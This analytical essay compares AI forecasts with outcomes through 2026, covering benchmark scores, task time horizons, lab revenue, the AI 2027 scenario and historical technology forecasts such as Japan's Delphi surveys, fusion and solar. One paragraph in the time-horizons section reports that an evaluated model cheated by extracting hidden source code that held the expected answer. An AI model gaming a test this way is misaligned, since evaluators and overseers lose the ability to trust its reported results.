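People who expected rapid AI progress made more accurate one-year forecasts. The AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, to forecast AI's results for the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened. The last column below shows the improvement that occurred divided by the improvement they expected.

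| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |

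Forecasters' largest underestimate was on Cybench. Some of them hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might draw attention to the danger of AI hacking.

In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had just joined. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% at the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

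Todd thinks one of his mistakes was to expect scores to rise by equal amounts. On the curve that scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. But a forecast that avoided this mistake would still have been too low. The best FrontierMath score rose by 0.78 in log-odds during 2025. At that rate it would have been about 55% in September 2026, so progress on this test must have sped up a great deal.

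The forecast with the largest error came from AI researchers, who predicted in December 2024 that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026).

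Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy".

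### Time horizons

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

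The median expert expected a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 8.4 months of the year, which is about 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. That is almost exactly the rate that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025. But AI progress had sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. From 1.5 hours, that rate gives about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

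The panel's longer-term forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Even if the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, it would reach that level around September 2027. The typical expert was therefore forecasting a marked slowdown, although the trend had so far only sped up.

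Cotra erred in the other direction when she revised her forecast of the 50% horizon. In January she guessed that it would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, and she later raised that to over 100 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours. Growth at the current rate would bring that to about 35 hours by the end of December. METR measured the 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the January forecast looks better than the revised one.

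The measurements are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for doubt about how long each task takes people, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual workers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR's 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Cotra's January forecast could be much too high or much too low, though 100 hours would still be too high.

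Multiplying a time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Growth sped up after AI passed 30 minutes, though a forecaster who knew of this difference might reasonably have expected it to slow.

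Sometimes a model's test result depends on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one task extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. If a forecaster and an evaluator haven't agreed on how to count such attempts, they may disagree about whether the forecast was right.

### Clear-cut tasks and real research

All these tasks have answers that an evaluator can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI does far worse at the research that companies give it. Naam used capability scores to extrapolate METR's trend to 1 September 2026, which gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. From OpenAI's internal data, Naam estimated that AI could be relied on only for research tasks of about 12 minutes, and from Google's, about nine minutes. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times the OpenAI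 figure and 177 times the Google one.

Naam is right that there is a gap, but these ratios probably exaggerate it. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, and METR's November measurement was almost the same but at only 50% success. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that AI can't do, however short they are. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, AI would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

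The gap is smaller for the 50% horizon. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

METR has also found weaknesses in AI models' work on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

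### Revenue, risk and work

Even forecasters who expected a lot from AI underestimated its revenue. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that the survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

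The AI Digest group overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The forecasters did no better than chance at predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the group was clearly better at predicting test scores.

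Forecasts for the wider economy have been more accurate. The panel mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

### Company leaders' dates

Company leaders have made some of the best-known predictions about work. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had graded five prominent AI forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

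| Forecast | Forecaster | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 2021 | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human | Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 | Missed |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025 | Correct |

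The Ledger aims to collect the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five doesn't estimate how often these forecasters are right. Its grades also depend on how each claim is interpreted. Hinton, for example, gave advice about training radiologists and predicted that AI would read scans better than they could. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which shows that the advice was bad but doesn't settle whether the prediction about scans was right.

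Grading a forecast only as right or wrong also leaves out how late the predicted event came. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that an openly available model about as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model in the fourth quarter.

Todd judges company leaders more favourably because he considers the length of the delay. When they said something would happen in six months, he says, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18. That is a small error, a year at most, but the wait could be three times as long as forecast. If the same ratio applied to a forecast that AGI was three years away, AGI could take up to nine years to arrive.

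### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* contains dated figures for test scores, revenue and computing power, so its writers could check it in detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to 75%. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
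|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The time-horizon graph that the group published in April 2025 contained an error. AI time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it.

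In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The scenario was faster than most of the group's members expected, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that their forecasts were too early. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested thinking of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean the group saw about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

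By November 2026, AI research appeared to have sped up earlier than the scenario predicted. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic to calculate that AI's contribution was five months ahead. In February, they had rated the same measure as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. Revenue and test scores are firmer evidence than this estimate, and test scores improved more slowly than the scenario predicted.

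### Which forecasters came closest

Experts' AI forecasts were closer to what happened than superforecasters' in the 2022 tournament. Todd finds the same for the past 18 months, and finds that the public was about as far off as superforecasters. But by spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. If AI can handle them before 2028, superforecasters will have been closer on that question.

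The AI Digest forecasters had the best record on tests, but they were forecasting only a year ahead, while those in the 2022 tournament were predicting results two or three years away. Their success may be due as much to the shorter period as to their high expectations.

Company leaders are difficult to rank against these groups because they choose what to predict, and often predict something vague, such as agents joining the workforce. Panel members answer precise questions written by others. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule would have helped with Cybench, but to apply it to time horizons, forecasters had to choose between the trend since 2019 and the faster recent one.

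### Whether errors on tests carry over to AGI

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament favour the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on how independent the results were. If they were fully independent, multiplying the probabilities in the first table gives 0.2% for experts and 0.003% for superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1. But better language models improved all three test scores and probably helped with the Olympiad too. If the four results were one surprise counted four times, the ratio would be only about 3 to 1. Epoch AI notes that the scores in its own review are also closely correlated.

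Scoring forecasts early also makes forecasters look too cautious. In 2026, for example, the 2054 date for AI solving a Millennium problem could be proved wrong only if AI had already solved one. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as a test score at the end of 2025, don't have this bias. Most of those were also too cautious, but usually by much less.

Forecasting errors can be hard to see on tests that AI has nearly mastered. On SWE-bench Verified, the models that Epoch AI had run could solve only 87% of the problems between them, so a forecast of 88% had little chance of being too low. Similarly, a FrontierMath score of 94% can't show whether AI is slightly or far beyond the level the test was built to measure.

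Even if experts do underestimate how fast AI improves on tests, it is unclear how far they should move their AGI dates. The panel's median expert expected AI to master eight-hour tasks in 2030 and, if AGI arrives this century, to reach AGI in 2050. Suppose AI masters eight-hour tasks in 2027 instead. If experts were wrong only about that step, they should keep the 20-year gap and move their AGI date to 2047. If they overestimated every wait by the same proportion, the four-year wait from 2026 has shrunk to one year, so the 24-year wait for AGI should shrink to six, which gives 2032.

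The smaller correction makes sense if tests don't measure the remaining obstacles well, and AI's weaker results in real research and in judgement suggest that they don't. Revenue supports a larger correction, because customers pay for useful work, not test scores. A date between 2032 and 2047 therefore seems more reasonable than either extreme, but test results alone can't narrow it much further.

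Forecasters' past accuracy also doesn't help much in deciding whose views about AI's future to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil disagree about AGI mainly because they interpret benchmark scores differently. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risks.

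One question in that tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, by 99 to 91.

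## Whether past technologies are a guide to AI

AI forecasters' track record leaves the date of AGI very uncertain, so people look to older technologies, mostly ones that are famous for failed forecasts. Fusion's slipping dates became a joke, and Hoekstra's chart of the IEA's solar projections spread because the projections were so far off. Few people talk about technologies that arrived on time. Large samples of forecasts are a better place to start, especially if someone collected the forecasts before knowing how they would turn out.

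### Japan's surveys of experts

Since 1971, the Japanese government has surveyed experts about every five years on when hundreds of technologies will arrive, up to 30 years ahead. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer it again. The organisers report the median date for each topic. Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) describes the series, which had grown to 1,149 topics by 1992.

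Many topics appear in more than one survey. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), by NISTEP, the government institute that runs the series, made 382 comparisons between identical topics in the 1992 and 1997 surveys.

| Field | Comparisons | Average date in 1992 survey | Average date in 1997 survey | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 15 | 2006.8 | 2010.7 | 0.8 |
| Communication | 19 | 2004.6 | 2009.2 | 0.9 |
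| Health | 35 | 2007.5 | 2012.4 | 1.0 |
| Space | 20 | 2009.9 | 2015.2 | 1.1 |
| Resources and energy | 49 | 2008.4 | 2015.8 | 1.5 |
| Production | 20 | 2005.9 | 2014.7 | 1.8 |
| All fields | 382 | 2006.8 | 2013.1 | 1.3 |

The forecast arrival date moved at least three years later in 342 cases and at least three years earlier in two. Fusion's slip rate of about 1 was therefore ordinary for a technology that experts were still waiting for.

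Much of this slippage could be rational. Technologies that arrived between the surveys didn't need to be included in the second one, so the repeated topics are mostly those that hadn't arrived. If each had a constant chance of arriving each year, its expected date would have slipped by five years over the five years between surveys, which leaves only 1.3 years to explain. Japan's economy also slumped during the 1990s, and one shock could have moved hundreds of dates at once. However, NISTEP left out topics whose new date was after 2026, which excludes some of the longest delays.

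Some forecast dates kept slipping for decades. In 1977, experts expected a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, the expected date was 2023, a slip rate of 0.9. The expected date for a traffic control system for large cities moved from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth, a slip rate of almost 1.

Forecast dates can also move later without any news about the technology. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the two rounds of a single survey and found that the dates for about 20% of topics were two or three years later in the second round. The respondents had learned what their colleagues thought, which may have been useful, but the change doesn't show that the technology had run into problems.

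### How many topics came true

In 1996 NISTEP's expert panels judged which topics from the earliest surveys had come true. These are their results for the 1971 survey.

| Forecast date | Topics | Fully realised by 1996 | Fully or partly realised by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–85 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–90 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–95 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
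| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% |

If the forecast dates were unbiased medians, more than half of the 560 topics due by 1995 should have arrived by 1996. About 26% had fully arrived, so the forecasts were clearly too early by that standard. They were not clearly too early if partial arrival counts, since 64% had arrived at least in part.

The lenient standard is very easy to meet, because a topic counts as partly realised if one of its parts has come true or if its wording is vague enough to allow a favourable reading. For example, in 1992 experts forecast that AI technology imitating the brain's thought process would exist by 2017. According to Yokoo, a panel judged this partly realised by the end of 2009, before most of the progress people now associate with AI.

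People who defend the surveys usually cite a success rate of about 70%, which includes topics that only partly came true. Yokoo gives that figure for the surveys from 1971 to 1992. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, found about the same rate for 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys. But the same institute's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reported that the share of topics that had fully come true about 20 years later fell from 28% for the 1971 survey to 10% for the 1992 survey. Experts may have become more optimistic, or the organisers may have chosen harder topics. Yokoo notes that later surveys included more basic science.

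Forecast dates sometimes slipped even when a technology was close. In 1971 experts expected scientists to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and experts in the 1997 survey expected them to clone livestock this way by 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered.

The surveys can also miss a technology. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 岸本 and 富澤 (2025) found 14 topics that mention AI in the 1992 survey, none in 2010 and 44 in the latest survey. The organisers had dropped AI two years before AlexNet's success with images. Even a high score wouldn't reflect that mistake, because scores cover only the topics the organisers chose.

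### What retrospective studies measure

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored old forecasts from many sources and tested whether nine attributes, including the technology, the forecasting method and the time horizon, affected accuracy. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about when something would happen, while experts' forecasts were the most accurate about whether it would happen.

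Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, had written a related report for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that report sampled 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, and analysts could verify 1,055 of the forecasts.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a five-year forecast could be off by 18 months and a 20-year forecast by six years. Even with this allowance, the share of correct forecasts fell from 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones (Kott and Perconti, 2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*).

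Kott and Perconti's own study looks far more encouraging. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s or so, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), so each forecast received four to ten scores. A technology counted as available if someone anywhere had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it to use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

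The gap between 14% and 76% comes partly from the scoring rules. If someone forecast in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count that as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss, because it came 15 years early and their rule allows an error of seven and a half. Kott and Perconti's sources also used 2020 as the horizon for every technology, so their scores don't measure whether forecasters who estimate a separate date for each technology tend to be early or late.

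Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come sooner than forecast as later. This supports the view that forecast errors have no consistent direction, but it is hard to reconcile with the Japanese surveys. The samples may differ, or the result may depend on how the researchers treated events that still hadn't happened. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts, because many are too vague to score and the evidence needed to check the others can be hard to find.

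The studies' findings are more consistent on which subjects are easiest to forecast. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how a panel judged 100 forecasts made in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel rated fewer than half as good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication as correct. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. AI forecasts might therefore be more accurate than fusion forecasts, but these results don't show whether AI forecasters will predict dates that are too early or too late.

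### The argument from comparison

People who cite fusion or solar power as a precedent for AI argue that forecasts of the older technology's arrival changed in a pattern, and that certain features of the technology caused that pattern. They also argue that AI shares those features, so forecasts of its arrival will change in the same way.

The patterns are real, but AI already fits the most common one badly. The forecast date moved at least three years earlier over five years in only two of the 382 Japanese comparisons, while the HLMI date in the surveys of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months. A fairer comparison would be with other technologies whose dates had suddenly moved earlier, but the Japanese sample has almost none. One was gene therapy for genetic disorders, whose date moved from 2016 to 2012. A panel later judged it partly realised by the end of 2009, so the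 experts seem to have moved its date too little. This is very weak support for the catch-up reading, because it is a single case and the panel was lenient.

The cause of a pattern is harder to establish. Six features that a technology may have or lack can combine in 64 ways, and there are only six well-documented histories here, from fusion to quantum computing, so almost any explanation can be made to fit. Mullins had more than a thousand verified forecasts and still couldn't build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes.

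The table sets out six plausible causes and how far AI shares them.

| Feature | Likely effect on dates | Supporting case | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady measured trend | Earlier, if forecasters ignore it | Solar | Yes for tests, unclear for AGI |
| Mass-produced parts | Earlier | Solar | Yes for chips |
| Physical construction | Later | Fusion, nuclear | Data centres and robots |
| Rare failures that do great harm | Later | Self-driving cars | Some uses |
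| Regulation | Later | Nuclear, self-driving cars | Little so far, but this could change |
| Funding that follows the forecast | Extends the current run | Fusion | Yes |

Albright suggested that the 1967 computer forecasts did well because steady trends in capability and cost were already visible. A visible trend leads to predictable revisions only if forecasters fail to extend it, as the IEA failed to do with solar. AI experts seem to have made the same mistake with time horizons, since their median forecast in spring 2026 implied a marked slowdown. But a date for reaching 1,400 GW can be read directly from the trend in solar capacity, whereas nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. The solar comparison is therefore a much better guide to forecasts of test results than to forecasts of AGI dates.

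Mass production explains why solar panels became cheap and nuclear reactors didn't. AI has a similar advantage, since chips are made in factories and a company can copy a trained model at very little cost. Cheap copies help a technology spread once it works, but most AGI forecasts are about when it will work. Factories make cars by the million, yet self-driving cars still came late because the difficult part was getting the software to drive safely.

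Technologies that require physical construction are often delayed, but space projects were an exception in the Japanese surveys. By 1996, only 13% of the 1971 survey's energy topics and 10% of its transport topics had fully come true, compared with 40% in information technology. Of the 18 space topics that NISTEP assessed from the 1977 survey, 44% had fully come true and 94% had come true at least partly. NISTEP notes that governments usually run space projects as national policy. Large hardware can arrive on time if someone keeps paying for it, and AI companies have been paying for data centres.

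Rare failures matter most where a single one can kill somebody, so they should delay AI in hospitals or on roads more than they delay AI research. In research, a coding system can run a test, fail and try again.

Regulation was a less common obstacle than the history of nuclear power suggests. The Japanese panels blamed technical problems for most of the failed topics, and cost for the next largest number. They blamed social problems, which include public opposition and regulation, less often, though these did hold back nuclear waste disposal.

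Funding can rise or fall with forecasts. After the 1973 oil crisis, Japanese experts listed many alternatives to oil, such as turning coal into liquid fuel. Oil prices later settled, and NISTEP found that cost had become a major obstacle to these alternatives. With fusion, later forecast dates led to smaller budgets and further delay. With AI, early dates attract investment, which pays for more chips and can bring AGI closer. If investors lost confidence, the same process would push dates back. This feedback makes long runs of forecasts moving in the same direction more likely, but it doesn't show which direction the next run will take.

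### AI that speeds up its own development

Unlike fusion reactors, AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Lifland and colleagues used METR's study of Anthropic to estimate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. If so, forecasts based on technologies that people developed by themselves will give arrival dates for AI that are too late.

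Using a technology to improve itself isn't entirely new, since engineers have used computers to design chips for decades. Chips improved steadily rather than at an ever-faster rate, because people and factories still limited the pace. AI would break with that precedent only if it replaced most of the human work. Sarma and colleagues write that planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

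The case for early dates depends only partly on further acceleration. The simplest extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues, which gave 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. Davidson's model gives superintelligence within about a year, but only if software improvements can keep accelerating progress without more hardware.

Sceptics reply that faster AI research won't speed up everything else. Suppose that AI able to do every job is ten years away at the old pace. The first six years are for AI research, and the last four are for building robots and collecting data from physical experiments, which can't start until the research is finished.

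| Speed of AI research | Total wait if physical work doesn't speed up | Total wait if physical work doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 years | 8 years |
| 1.7 times | 7.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 times | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Unlimited | 4 years | 2 years |

Once research is ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves little time, because almost all the remaining wait is for physical work. This is a strong objection to forecasts that machines will soon do every task, and a stronger one to forecasts that they will soon be widely used, where Brooks's evidence about adoption applies. It is a weak objection to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, which needs no robots. Better AI could also shorten the physical work by designing robots and running experiments more efficiently.

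### Delays that people choose

Forecast dates for AI could also move later because people decide to slow its development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing and that let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

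Suppose AGI will take four more rounds of this kind, and companies can't do other useful work during the waits. The rule would add 240 to 360 days, so AGI that would have arrived in January 2030 would arrive in late 2030 instead. A forecaster who predicted January would be wrong without having misjudged the technology. The engineers behind the 1976 fusion plan were in the same position, because their dates depended on money that Congress never provided.

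Forecasters can deal with this by stating a condition, as Lifland and colleagues do when they assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Forecasters should also define "substantial" in advance. If it's unclear whether a 60-day wait counts, a forecaster who was wrong could blame the wait. Lifland and colleagues also want their condition to fail, because they are urging companies to pause before building a superhuman AI researcher. If the forecast helps persuade companies to pause, the system will arrive later than they predicted.

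A forecast without such a condition should already include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2032 at full speed and in 2035 with a slowdown, and gives the slowdown a 40% chance. The mean date is then 2033.2. If governments agree to slow down, the date moves 1.8 years later, and if they refuse, it moves 1.2 years earlier:

0.4 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0

The letter and Amodei's plan are therefore reasons to give a later date now, but not to expect a careful forecaster's date to keep moving later.

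### How much weight to give fusion and solar

Someone who thinks AI is partly like fusion and partly like solar power can combine the two records. Over 30 years, fusion's expected arrival date moved about 0.95 years later each year. The projected wait for 1,400 GW of solar capacity was 35 years in 2015, about ten in 2018 and about two in 2022, shrinking by roughly a third each year.

Suppose a forecast is W years away. After a year of solar-like revision the wait is 0.66W, but a calendar year has also passed, so the forecast date has moved by 1 − 0.34W years. If f is the weight on fusion, then

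expected revision = f × 0.95 + (1 − f) × (1 − 0.34W)

The table gives the expected change in the forecast date over the next year. A minus sign means that the date moves earlier.

| Weight on fusion | 20 years away | 10 years away | 3 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| 25% | −4.1 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| 50% | −2.4 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| 75% | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| 100% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

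For a forecast 20 years away, the date should move earlier on average unless fusion gets more than about 86% of the weight, because the solar revisions were so much larger. At ten years, that threshold is about 72%. At three years, even a purely solar-like pattern wouldn't move the date earlier. Two people who agree about the history can therefore expect opposite revisions if one is looking at a survey median and the other at a forecast like Kokotajlo's.

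With equal weights and a forecast ten years away, the date would move about eight months earlier on average, but that figure combines two very different outcomes, in which the date moves either about a year later or more than two years earlier. The solar rule is also unreliable close to arrival. In 2022 the projected wait was about two years, but the world passed 1,400 GW the next year.

The Japanese surveys support putting nearly all the weight on fusion, while the record of AI tests favours solar. For AGI, the lack of a clear threshold and the physical work involved are reasons to avoid a weight near either end. Anyone who settles on a weight should adjust their own forecast date immediately, because the martingale property means that a forecast should already include any revision the forecaster expects to make. The table is more useful for predicting survey medians, because groups tend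 to revise slowly even when their members don't.
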